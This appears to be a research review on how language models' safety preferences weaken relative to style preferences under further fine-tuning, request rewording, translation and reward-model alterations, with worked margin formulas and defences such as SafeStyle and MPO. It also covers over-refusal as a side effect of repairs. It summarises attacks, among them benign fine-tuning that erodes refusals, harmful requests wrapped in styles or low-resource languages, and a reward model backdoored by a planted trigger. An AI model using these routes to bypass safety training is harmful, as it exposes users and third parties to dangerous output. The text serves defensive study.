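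The methods also share a problem with confounded data. Preference pairs, the examples in the *Deep Value Benchmark* and the outputs used for reward recovery can all fail to show whether safety ranks above style when the safer option usually has the favoured style too.

The internal methods would be most useful combined with the margin. Researchers could compute the conflict margin for a set of prompts, remove the direction that a harm probe uses, and recompute the margin. If the margin falls sharply for both ordinary and reworded refusals, while removing random directions has little effect, the preference depends on something the probe detects. If the margin falls only for refusals that begin with "I can't help", the probe is probably detecting that phrase.

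## What does further fine-tuning do to each preference?

Many organisations train a released model again on their own data, such as medical consultations or loan decisions. This changes the weights that hold the model's safety and style preferences, even if the new data have nothing to do with harm. Most of the evidence concerns safety and comes from refusal rates and harmfulness scores in open-weight models with up to about 13 billion parameters. Reward margins would show how far each preference moved and are easy to recalculate after each round of training.

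### Tracking a margin through training

Call the model after preference tuning π_old, the same model after further fine-tuning π_new, and the original reference model π_ref. For any response, the log ratio splits into two parts:

log[π_new/π_ref] = log[π_old/π_ref] + log[π_new/π_old]

Multiplying by β and subtracting one response's value from the other's gives the new margin:

new margin = old margin + β · (log[π_new(y₁|x)/π_old(y₁|x)] − log[π_new(y₂|x)/π_old(y₂|x)])

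The table continues the worked example, with β = 0.1 and invented log-probabilities for the model after further fine-tuning.

| Response | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −40 | −52 | −12 |
| Harmful answer | −90 | −74 | +16 |
| Formatted answer | −200 | −196 | +4 |
| Plain answer | −205 | −204 | +1 |

The safety margin falls to 3.5 + 0.1 · (−12 − 16) = 0.7, and the style margin rises to 1.0 + 0.1 · (4 − 1) = 1.3, so the style margin is now larger. A test that checks only which response ranks first would show no change, because both margins are still positive.

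The refusal rate might not show the change either. The refusal's log-probability is still 22 higher than the harmful answer's, so the refusal is about 3.6 billion times as probable. We can't estimate the refusal rate from this pair alone, because the model could write many other harmful answers, but a margin can shrink a lot before behaviour changes.

The second term of the formula doesn't include the reference model, so researchers can measure how much a margin changed even if the developer never released the reference. They do need the reference to calculate the old margin. If they use π_old as the reference instead, they get −2.8 for safety and 0.3 for style, which reflect only the latest training.

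Comparing 0.7 with 1.3 still requires a common scale, unless researchers use the conflict margin from the four-response design. The change in that margin depends on only two responses, the plain safe one and the styled unsafe one. If further training raises the log-probability of the styled unsafe response more than that of the plain safe one, the model's preference for style has grown relative to its preference for safety.

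### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) credits them with first showing that fine-tuning on an ordinary instruction dataset, with no harmful examples, can make a leading model comply with more harmful requests. The refusal accuracy of that model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell by up to 30% after fine-tuning on a few thousand harmless examples, according to *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025).

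Newer experiments use far less data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions and answers. They started from three versions of each model: the released one, one trained on 256 extra safety examples, and one trained on about 10,000. They then sent the models harmful requests and used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers judged unsafe. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices.

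| Starting model | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | 100 with LoRA | 5,000 with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
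| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples updated the weights only 25 times, yet the models then answered most harmful requests. Even the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, which had answered no harmful requests beforehand, ended with the highest rate in the table. Fine-tuning on another dataset, Dolly, gave similar rates, from 64.5% to 79.6%.

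However, the training also damaged the released Llama model's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Few organisations would deploy a model that damaged. LoRA preserved most of the MMLU score and, with 100 examples, most of the safety, but it preserved less of the safety as the number of examples grew.

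Milder training still weakens refusals if the data consist of general instructions. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers seven chat models, each fine-tuned with LoRA three times per dataset. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, on Dolly in 18, and on Code-Alpaca in 15. Harmful compliance rose by a median of 22, 22 and 15 percentage points, respectively. Task-specific data mostly changed compliance by only a few points. Runs that differed only in their random seed were up to 26 points apart.

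Seth and colleagues found a similar pattern across four models. Training on maths lowered the average refusal rate by at most 5.6 points, and training on Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on code barely changed the rate for Qwen3 4B but lowered it by 64.5 points for Llama 3.2 3B. General instruction data may reduce refusals more because it trains a model to answer whatever it is asked, although neither study isolates this cause.

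Even maths data sometimes makes a model less safe. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B with LoRA on 100 school maths problems, and its average harmfulness score rose from 1.24 to 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised it only to 2.68. With Llama 3.2 3B, the same maths data left the score at 1.10, against 1.11 before training. The subject of the training data is therefore a poor predictor of how much safety a particular model will lose.

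### Fifteen dimensions at once

A study that measures only refusals can't show whether safety is unusually fragile or whether everything the model learned in tuning is shifting. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) tracked 15 dimensions, including refusal, truthfulness, flattery, bias and instruction-following. The study trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths or programming, using supervised fine-tuning in some runs and, in others, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify as correct.

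| Result, averaged over the two subjects | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clearly shifted | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Equivalent to the original, within 5 points | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Unclear | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The 60 results cover every combination of model and measure. Supervised training moved 28 in the desirable direction and 30 in the undesirable one, so its effects were mixed. Safety, factual accuracy and controllability (for example, accepting correction) were among the areas that changed most.

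The closest measure to style is IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, such as a required number of sections. Qwen2.5 3B's score fell by 7.4 points early in maths training and had fallen by 11.8 points by the end. But IFEval doesn't measure whether a model prefers a format, so a model could become worse at writing exactly three bullet points and still give bulleted text a higher reward.

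Elcock and colleagues also added a penalty to supervised training for moving away from the starting model. In two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points. The penalty keeps π_new close to π_old, so in the margin formula it should limit changes to both safety and style. It also reduced desirable changes. Because the training prompts were maths and coding problems, any protection for answers to harmful requests was indirect.

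### Sensitive weights and opening words

Fine-tuning may weaken safety because refusals depend on a small part of the model. Springer and colleagues cite work in which removing a specific 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% did almost nothing. This makes the damage from harmless data puzzling, because a random change to billions of weights would almost entirely miss a few sensitive directions.

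Their answer is that training follows a curved path. They define safety as the average log-probability of ideal responses, so a loss of safety includes a fall in the refusal's log-probability, which is half of the safety margin. For small changes in the weights, the loss grows with the square of the distance moved in a sensitive direction:

loss ≈ ½ · λ · (distance)²

Here λ measures how sharply the model's probabilities respond to movement in that direction. Suppose the first update doesn't move the weights in the sensitive direction at all, but the slope of the training loss changes along the path and bends later updates toward it. With a constant acceleration γ, the distance after training time t is ½γt², as for a falling object. Substituting this gives:

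loss ≈ ½ · λ · (½γt²)² = λγ²t⁴/8

In that case, training for twice as long multiplies the loss by 16. Safety could look stable at first and fail soon afterwards, even though the training hadn't changed.

The formula describes only early training, and damage is inevitable only if the training path curves into the directions to which safety is sensitive. Springer and colleagues confirmed that a few directions dominate, but they did not test the fourth-power law directly because the acceleration was too computationally demanding to calculate. Instead, they measured how far the finished update moved in the sensitive directions. In full fine-tuning, it mostly moved farther for datasets that did more harm, but in LoRA runs the relationship was unclear.

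Guo and colleagues place the fragile part near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the safety sensitivity of one component in the last layer had grown 11.2 times, while its sensitivity on a science test had grown 1.2 times. The middle layers still produced a rising refusal signal, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it. Copying the original model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the difference between the two signals, but this is weak evidence about location because the final state almost entirely determines the next word.

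Their test of opening words is more persuasive. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate of the damaged Llama model with 10,000 safety examples from 59.6% to 2.1%. The phrase contains no information about harm, so the model must have retained most of what it needed to refuse. For the version with 256 safety examples, the rate fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words were only part of the problem.

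### A pull back toward earlier behaviour

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Jiaming Ji and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different explanation, called elasticity. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory this way: each dataset pulls on the model in proportion to the dataset's size and how far the model has moved from it. There is far more pretraining data than preference data, so later training tends to return the model toward its pretrained behaviour. The theory also predicts that more thoroughly aligned models return faster, because they have moved further away.

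Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, split the change in safety during supervised training into two forces. The driving force comes from the new data and depends on whether they resemble the model's safe or unsafe responses. The rebound force comes from the model's existing habits. In the simplest version, which ignores similarities between different words, the rebound is:

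rebound = −p · N₊ + (1 − p) · N₋

Here p is the probability that the model's response is safe. N₊, the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words given that the response turns out safe, measures how narrow the safe responses are. N₋ is the same sum for unsafe responses. A negative rebound pushes the model away from safety.

Suppose p is 0.9 and N₋ is 0.1. If every safe response starts with the same word, N₊ is 1 and the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If safe responses are spread evenly over four first words, N₊ is 4 · 0.25² = 0.25 and the rebound is −0.225 + 0.01 = −0.215. The rebound is about four times as strong for the model with one stock opening.

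To test this, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of safe responses, ranging from one fixed template to answers in deliberately varied styles. They then trained the models on either harmful answers or the Alpaca dataset. Models that had learned from narrower data lost safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. Varying the style of safe responses may therefore make a safety preference last longer. The researchers couldn't measure the forces in models of this size, so the results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm its formula.

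They also found that models with more initial safety training relearned safety faster after losing it, even when their safety scores had returned to the starting level. A simple pull toward pretraining doesn't explain this difference. The same thing happened with models trained to write positive or negative film reviews. Sentiment resembles a style preference because it is a matter of tone, but the safety and sentiment runs were separate, so they can't show which preference changes faster.

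### When the new examples conflict with old habits

A third explanation is that individual examples cause gradient conflict, where the weight changes that help a model fit a new example also undo its safety training. To test this on Llama 3.1 8B, Guo and colleagues used two published ranking methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict.

| Starting model | Random 100 | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
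|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Avoiding conflict lowered the attack success rate in five of the six comparisons, but the rate never fell below 52%. At least by these methods' measurements, conflict makes the damage worse, but the damage can occur without it.

Bach and colleagues provide the most direct link between style and safety. They ranked examples from Dolly by gradient size, which indicates how much training on an example changes the weights. They then fine-tuned models on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. For Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients, 12.7% with random examples and 5.8% with examples near the median. The order was the same for Llama 3.1 8B.

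The examples with large gradients differed from the others mainly in form. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the moderate group and 201.7 for the group with the smallest gradients. Many were classifications or short factual answers, where the tuned model would normally write much more. So the examples that differed most from the model's usual style also reduced its safety the most.

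This doesn't prove that the change of style caused the loss of safety. Short answers differ from long ones in subject and task as well as form, and averaging over fewer tokens may produce larger gradients. In a later experiment, limiting the size of each update hardly helped, which suggests that the kind of example matters as well as the size of the update. Training on the same answers in different styles would be a cleaner test.

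### What each explanation predicts for style

These theories were written to explain safety, but each has implications for style. The predictions below are inferences from the theories, not results.

| Explanation | Expected effect on a style preference |
|---|---|
| Safety depends on a few sensitive directions | Style survives unless it depends on the same directions or equally sensitive ones |
| Safety depends on the opening words | Style lasts longer, because formatting recurs throughout a response |
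| Training pulls the model back toward pretraining | Style weakens along with safety, because preference tuning strengthened both |
| Narrow habits rebound faster | A style learned from one template fades faster than one learned from varied examples |
| New examples conflict with old habits | Style moves toward the style of the new examples |

None of these studies measured a style preference in the same runs as safety. Elcock and colleagues used IFEval, as did Seth and colleagues, but it has the limitation described above. Bach and colleagues described the form of the training data but not the style their models preferred after training.

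An experiment could separate some of the explanations by fine-tuning on plain and formatted versions of the same harmless dataset. If further fine-tuning mainly moves the model back toward its pretrained behavior, the preference for formatting should weaken with both versions. If the style of the new examples matters more, the preference should weaken with the plain version and grow with the formatted one. Measuring the safety margin in the same runs would show whether the two preferences move together. In the worked example, the preference for safety weakened while the preference for style grew, which would be hard to explain by a general return to pretrained behavior.

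### Does tuning mainly teach style?

A 2023 paper on LIMA, a model trained on a small set of examples, introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment training mostly changes a model's output style and adds little to its abilities. Huang and colleagues connect the hypothesis with later findings that alignment changes a model's probabilities most at the start of a response and for words that mark style. If safety were only a style, comparing a model's preference for safety with its preference for style would make little sense.

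But "style" in this hypothesis covers everything about how a model uses what it learned in pretraining, including whether it answers a dangerous question. Style margins use a narrower definition that holds content fixed. A refusal and a working guide to a break-in differ in content, even if the model could write both before tuning. The hypothesis can therefore be right about abilities without implying that style margins are wider than safety margins.

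Further fine-tuning seems to change whether a model uses its information about which requests are harmful more than whether it has that information. A model that refuses again when given the words "I'm sorry" hasn't lost the ability to refuse. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* finds that the model's hidden states also still separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

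The evidence that tuning teaches only a way of talking is much weaker. In *RM-Bench*, the HH-RLHF model usually ranked refusals first even when the competing response was in the short, plain style it preferred, so it had learned something about refusing beyond that style.

Margins could help show how shallow a safety preference is, meaning how much it depends on the first few words of a response. In the worked example, further training lowered the refusal's log-probability by 12. If 10 of those units came from the first few words, the model would be less likely to begin a refusal, but nearly as likely as before to finish one it had begun. If the drop were spread over the whole response, adding an opening phrase would do much less to restore the refusal. Researchers could make the same calculation for formatted answers to see whether the style preference also depends on how a response begins.

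### Repairs that restore refusals

A small number of safety examples is often enough to restore safety. After training on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with 10 safety examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. On three tests of knowledge and reading, most of the repaired Llama models' scores stayed about the same or improved, but one fell by 10.6 points. These tests have fixed answer choices, so they wouldn't detect changes in the length or formatting of ordinary answers.

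Developers can also add safety examples before the damage occurs. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) suggests mixing a few dozen of the original model's own refusals into the new training data, with five copies of each, and checking for over-refusal. These should be less likely than another model's refusals to teach the model a new way of refusing. The paper also recommends running the automatic safety judge on harmless prompts, because the judge's scores may change when the model's writing style does, and this could be mistaken for a change in safety.

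Bach and colleagues filter the training data for examples with moderate gradients instead of adding safety data. Over four rounds of training on different subjects, this lowered the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. A penalty for moving away from the aligned model helped far less, with rates of 33.5% and 43.6%. The filter increased computation by 51%. It probably also preserves more of the model's usual style, because it removes many of the very short answers, but the researchers tested only safety and task performance.

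Das and colleagues' method penalises weight changes in directions that strongly affect refusals. They report up to 50% less drift than ordinary fine-tuning, with similar scores on language tasks. Springer and colleagues argue that such protection weakens during training if it covers a fixed set of directions, because the sensitive directions change. Whether the penalty also preserves a style preference would depend on how much that preference relies on the protected directions.

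Published repair methods are difficult to compare because their developers usually test them on different damaged models. Seth and colleagues put several through the same tests. Task arithmetic adds a "safety vector" to the fine-tuned model's weights, SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning while limiting updates that interfere with safety, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the fine-tuned model to avoid harmful answers. The table gives the average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests.

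| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

All the repairs raised the refusal rate, and 9 of the 12 results are higher than the original model's. This could mean better safety, a stronger general preference for refusing, or both. Seth and colleagues warn that the average doesn't distinguish appropriate refusals from indiscriminate ones, and they score over-refusal separately. A model can also have good refusal scores and still be damaged in other ways. Another repair, SCRUB, reduced accuracy on school maths problems to zero.

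Task arithmetic could easily change style as well. The safety vector is the difference between the weights of a model tuned by DPO on HH-RLHF and those of the model before that tuning:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α · (HH-RLHF-tuned weights − original weights)

The constant α sets the strength of the repair. The vector contains everything the model learned from DPO, not only safety, so adding it might also pass on a preference for short, plain text and needless refusals, like that of the HH-RLHF model in *RM-Bench*. Refusal rates and maths scores can't rule this out.

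A fuller test would record the safety margin, the style margin and the preference for refusing harmless requests before fine-tuning, after it and after the repair. Suppose two repairs each raise the safety margin in the worked example from 0.7 back to 3.5. The first leaves the style margin at 1.3, while the second, which uses only short, plain refusals, lowers it to −0.6. Both models might refuse the same harmful requests, but the second would now favour plain text when answering harmless questions.

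## Can surface changes or adversarial pressure weaken a safety preference?

A safety preference can fail without any change to the model's weights. Rewording can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, or lead a reward model to rank the harmful answer first. The wording can change in the user's request or in the response being scored. The style of fine-tuning data can also make a model more vulnerable to requests in that style. Studies of requests and fine-tuning data mostly report attack success rates, while studies of responses mostly use explicit reward models. The main exception is a study of multilingual safety, which computes a margin from the tuned model's own probabilities.

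### When the request asks for a style

Many requests specify a form, as in "create a list of healthy snacks", and so do many of the harmful requests in safety benchmarks. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, tested whether the form affects safety. They had GPT-4o cut requests from seven benchmarks down to their harmful core, using only words from the original. After dropping the 4% that GPT-4o couldn't shorten, they had original and shortened versions of 2,134 requests and checked 100 by hand.

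They sent both versions to 36 tuned models from seven families. The full requests had a higher attack success rate than the cores alone in 32 of the models. The rise was largest for Mistral models and smaller for Gemma and Llama models, some of which had a lower rate with the full requests. The rise did not depend significantly on a model's size or release date.

This comparison is imperfect because "getting onto a neighbour's wifi" is only a phrase, while "create a list of ways to get onto a neighbour's wifi" is a request. A model might respond to the phrase with a definition or a question, and either would count as safe. Some of the words that GPT-4o removed also asked for detailed instructions, so the full request may invite a more harmful answer.

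In a smaller experiment that helps with this problem, Xiao and colleagues added each of six styles to 50 harmful cores they had prepared by hand. On average over the 36 models, the attack success rate rose by 1.5 percentage points for a list, 3.5 for code, 5.1 for a legal document, 10.2 for a poem, 13.4 for a news story and 28.7 for Shakespearean English. Asking for a list also turns a phrase into a request, yet it made almost no difference, so the larger rises probably come from the styles themselves.

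None of this measures a style preference as the four-response design defines it, because the user asked for the style. A model that writes the harmful poem may be prioritizing the user's instructions over safety, whatever style it would choose on its own.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for the source of the effect in the public instruction data used to train the OLMo models. Style phrases that made harmful requests succeed were more common in those data than style phrases that did not. Models may therefore learn to associate familiar phrasings with harmless requests.

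### Fine-tuning on one style

To test this idea, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless tasks from Alpaca. Different versions of the data used the same tasks, worded as requests for a list, as requests for a poem, in their original varied phrasing or with no style specified. GPT-4o wrote the responses.

Every version of the training data raised the attack success rate, as ordinary fine-tuning often does. List-style data raised it the most overall, including for harmful requests in other styles, and data with varied phrasing raised it the least. The rate rose most sharply when a harmful request had the same style as the training data. Adding more examples without a style greatly reduced this effect.

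The model learned more than a fixed phrase. List-style training made harmful requests for a list succeed more often, even when their wording differed from the training instructions. The success rate rose much less for requests that shared only their opening words with the training data and didn't ask for the same style.

The experiment shows that the style of harmless data can affect safety even when the tasks stay the same. But it measured attack success rates, so we don't know how much the safety margin shrank or whether the model's style preference grew.

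The damage can also extend beyond the trained style. In a larger experiment with 10,000 examples per style, training on legal documents raised the success rate of legal-style harmful requests by 56.7 points and that of the original benchmark requests by 52.3 points. Training on news stories raised the success rate of news-style requests by 34.2 points but that of the original requests by only 0.8.

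### Fifty safety examples in the matching style

Xiao and colleagues propose a defence called SafeStyle, which mixes 50 safety examples into the 10,000 instructions. Each example pairs a refusal with a harmful request that asks for the same style as the rest of the data. For datasets with many styles, GPT-4o adds common style phrases from the data to the 50 examples.

The table shows changes from the original Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. The win rate compares the model's answers with GPT-4o's on harmless requests in the training style, controlling for length.

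| Training style | Attack success, no safety data | Attack success, safety data in varied styles | Attack success, SafeStyle | Win rate, no safety data | Win rate, SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 | +8.6 | +7.0 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 | +16.8 | +16.6 |
| News | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 | +7.5 | +7.2 |
| Legal | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 | +19.7 | +16.4 |
| Shakespeare | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
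| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

Matching the style made a large difference for poems but very little for lists. Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Qwen and a Gemma model, and SafeStyle lowered the attack success rate below its starting level in all 18 combinations of model and style.

Adding safety data usually reduced the win rate only slightly. The average drop across the 18 combinations was about half a point, and the largest was 5.6 points, for Qwen2.5 3B trained on Shakespearean English. Using more than 50 examples lowered the attack success rate further but also reduced the win rate.

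On Dolly, which has mixed styles, matching the style of the safety examples added little. Llama's attack success rate rose by 41.6 points without safety data, but fell by 3.7 points with safety examples in their original styles and by 4.5 with SafeStyle. SafeStyle therefore seems most useful when a developer trains on one distinctive style.

The win rates come from everyday requests, so they would not reveal whether SafeStyle also increases over-refusal.

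### The safety margin in other languages

Translation changes the words of a request but is meant to preserve its meaning. To study how this affects safety, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, translated 100 harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe response, from English into five languages. For three tuned models, they calculated the reward gap, which is the safe response's average log-probability per token minus the unsafe response's. This is a SimPO margin with β = 1, so it needs no reference model. They also sent the requests to the models and recorded the attack success rate, shown here in brackets as a percentage.

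| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 (9) | 2.32 (0) | 1.87 (13) |
| Chinese | 0.36 (22) | 0.69 (9) | 1.81 (9) |
| Arabic | 0.60 (15) | 0.76 (4) | 0.78 (20) |
| Korean | 0.29 (50) | 0.44 (14) | 0.69 (21) |
| Bengali | 0.04 (55) | 0.42 (24) | 0.14 (69) |
| Swahili | 0.05 (57) | 0.41 (26) | 0.20 (98) |

Languages with wider gaps generally have lower attack success rates. Gemma follows this pattern exactly, and for Llama only Bengali and Swahili are out of order. This is some of the most direct evidence that a margin can track how a model behaves. But Gemma in Chinese and Qwen in Korean both have a gap of 0.69, with attack success rates of 9% and 21%, so the same gap doesn't imply the same level of safety in different models.

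The English gap may also be too wide. In the same project's training data, where Llama has the same average English gap, the safe response in English is a refusal that the model itself generated, and the safe responses in other languages are machine translations of it. A model usually assigns a higher probability to its own sentences than to translated ones, whether or not they are harmful.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated the DPO margin, using the pretrained base models as references, and found that a wider margin did not reliably indicate a safer model. For Llama, the margin was 27.0 in English and 32.2 in Bengali, although harmful requests succeeded far more often in Bengali. For Qwen, it was widest in Swahili, where 98% of attacks succeeded. They attribute this to the choice of reference model, the lack of length normalisation and the mismatch between a log ratio and the probabilities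 used to generate text. A wide DPO margin can also reflect a large gain from a low starting point. The models' developers never released the intermediate models that would have been proper references, so this result doesn't show how a correctly computed DPO margin would perform.

### Training to close the gap

Multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO) trains a model to make its gap in other languages more like the gap in its dominant language, which is English for Llama and Gemma. For each pair, the main part of the loss is:

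(β · gap in the other language − original gap in the dominant language)²

With Llama's average gaps and β = 1, the loss for Swahili starts at (0.05 − 1.58)² = 2.34. If training widens the Swahili gap to 1.00, the loss falls to 0.34. A second term keeps the model's internal representations of requests in the dominant language close to what they were before training. Zhao and colleagues used β = 1.5 for Gemma and Qwen, so the loss there is lowest when the other language's gap is two-thirds of the dominant language's. Qwen has two dominant languages, English and Chinese, and the main Qwen results use the Chinese gap as the target because that worked better.

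On MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful requests in several languages, MPO cut Llama's average attack success rate from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO on the same data cut it to 14.7%. MPO lowered the rate from 49.5% to 12.4% in Bengali and from 37.8% to 10.8% in Swahili. Llama's scores for knowledge and conversation changed little, and its maths score in languages other than English rose.

Other versions of the training give stronger evidence that the gap influences behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues used the narrow Bengali gap as the target instead of the English one, Llama's average attack success rate rose to 58.2%. Replacing the English gap with a large constant improved safety but badly damaged general ability, so a wider gap isn't always better. Without length normalisation, MPO made the model less safe, with an attack success rate of 45.1%.

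MPO helped Qwen much less, lowering its average attack success rate only from 37.6% to 30.3% and leaving the Swahili rate above 92%. However, the scoring counts irrelevant answers as successful attacks, and Qwen often writes irrelevant text in Bengali and Swahili. Part of its apparent safety problem is therefore poor command of those languages.

### Edits that flip a reward model

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered response pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. A reward model they trained in the standard way ranked 84.6% of the original safety pairs correctly and 75.3% of the altered ones. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on safety pairs, compared with 4.9 to 6.6 points on the other subjects.

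Another version of the model, trained to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, lost less safety accuracy when responses were paraphrased (3.9 points). But it started from a lower accuracy, 78.9%, and scored 73.1% over all the altered safety pairs, slightly below the standard model. Its training data contained no explicit safety examples, which may explain why it was more consistent but not more accurate.

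*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measures the worst case rather than the average. It tests four explicit reward models on 2,312 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and counts how many correct rankings an alteration can reverse. One alteration paraphrases both responses repeatedly until the ranking flips or the attempts run out. Another appends a negative remark to the better response and a positive remark to the worse one. The third uses a trigger word planted in one model by corrupting 10% of its training data.

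| Reward model | Correct at first | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by added remarks | Flipped by planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% | not tested |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% | not tested |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% | not tested |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% | 92.5% |

The largest loss occurred in a model deliberately sabotaged with a planted trigger. Only about 5.5% of all pairs were ranked correctly both with and without the trigger. Among ordinary models, Beaver-7B lost the most, when the researchers added remarks. Its developers had trained it for safety, but its initial accuracy was close to guessing, so it had little preference to lose on these pairs.

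The remarks also change more than style, since a response that describes itself as misleading is arguably worse even if the rest of its text is unchanged. The paraphrases test surface form better, and they flipped more than a third of the correct rankings in both Skywork models. The Skywork series is among the least sensitive to length and formatting on *RM-Bench*, but it is evidently still sensitive to rewording.

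### What the sparse autoencoder recovers

A sparse autoencoder translates a model's hidden state into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses these features to repair the rankings in two ways, without retraining the reward model. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features whose activity rises most in altered responses. Residual correction uses all the features to learn a small adjustment to the reward.

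The next table gives the share of flipped harmlessness pairs that each method ranked correctly again. The ranges cover all the models tested.

| Alteration | Feature steering | Residual correction |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 25.5–44.0% | 20.5–65.3% |
| Added remarks | 25.2–60.5% | 81.3–100% |
| Planted trigger | 95.1% | 21.3% |

Added remarks and triggers leave a distinctive trace that the methods can target. Paraphrases spread their effect over many words, and in the poisoned model, suppressing 200 random features worked almost as well as suppressing the selected ones (34.8% against 35.4%). As a side effect, steering lowered the Qwen-based model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to about 60%, while residual correction barely changed it.

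Residual correction carried over only partly to new alterations. In the Llama-based Skywork model, it recovered 81.3% of the pairs flipped by familiar remarks, 68.7% of those flipped by unfamiliar remarks, and only 17.8% of those flipped by a different language model's paraphrases. The method is therefore much better at removing a known kind of manipulation than at making a reward depend on meaning.

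### Weak preference or failed recognition

When a model answers a harmful request, it may have recognised the harm and still favoured answering, or it may have treated the request as harmless. A developer could strengthen a weak preference with more safety pairs, but would need to train the model on more varied forms of harmful requests if it failed to recognise the harm.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds two directions in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by comparing each model's average representations of harmful and harmless requests. The direction measured at the end of the user's request indicates harm, and the one measured just before the answer begins indicates refusal. The two directions are nearly unrelated in the later layers, so a model can represent harm without moving toward a refusal.

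Successful attacks exploited this separation in different ways. One family of attacks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, another suppressed the harm signal, and a third suppressed both. The harm signal often returned while the model was writing its answer, strongly in the first two families and more weakly in the third, but by then the model had begun to comply.

Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate both signals together, at the request and during the answer. This cut the average attack success rate more than fourfold in both models without increasing over-refusal. The result suggests a missing link between recognition and refusal is part of the problem. But the training also included ordinary refusal examples, so the improvement doesn't come from the link alone.

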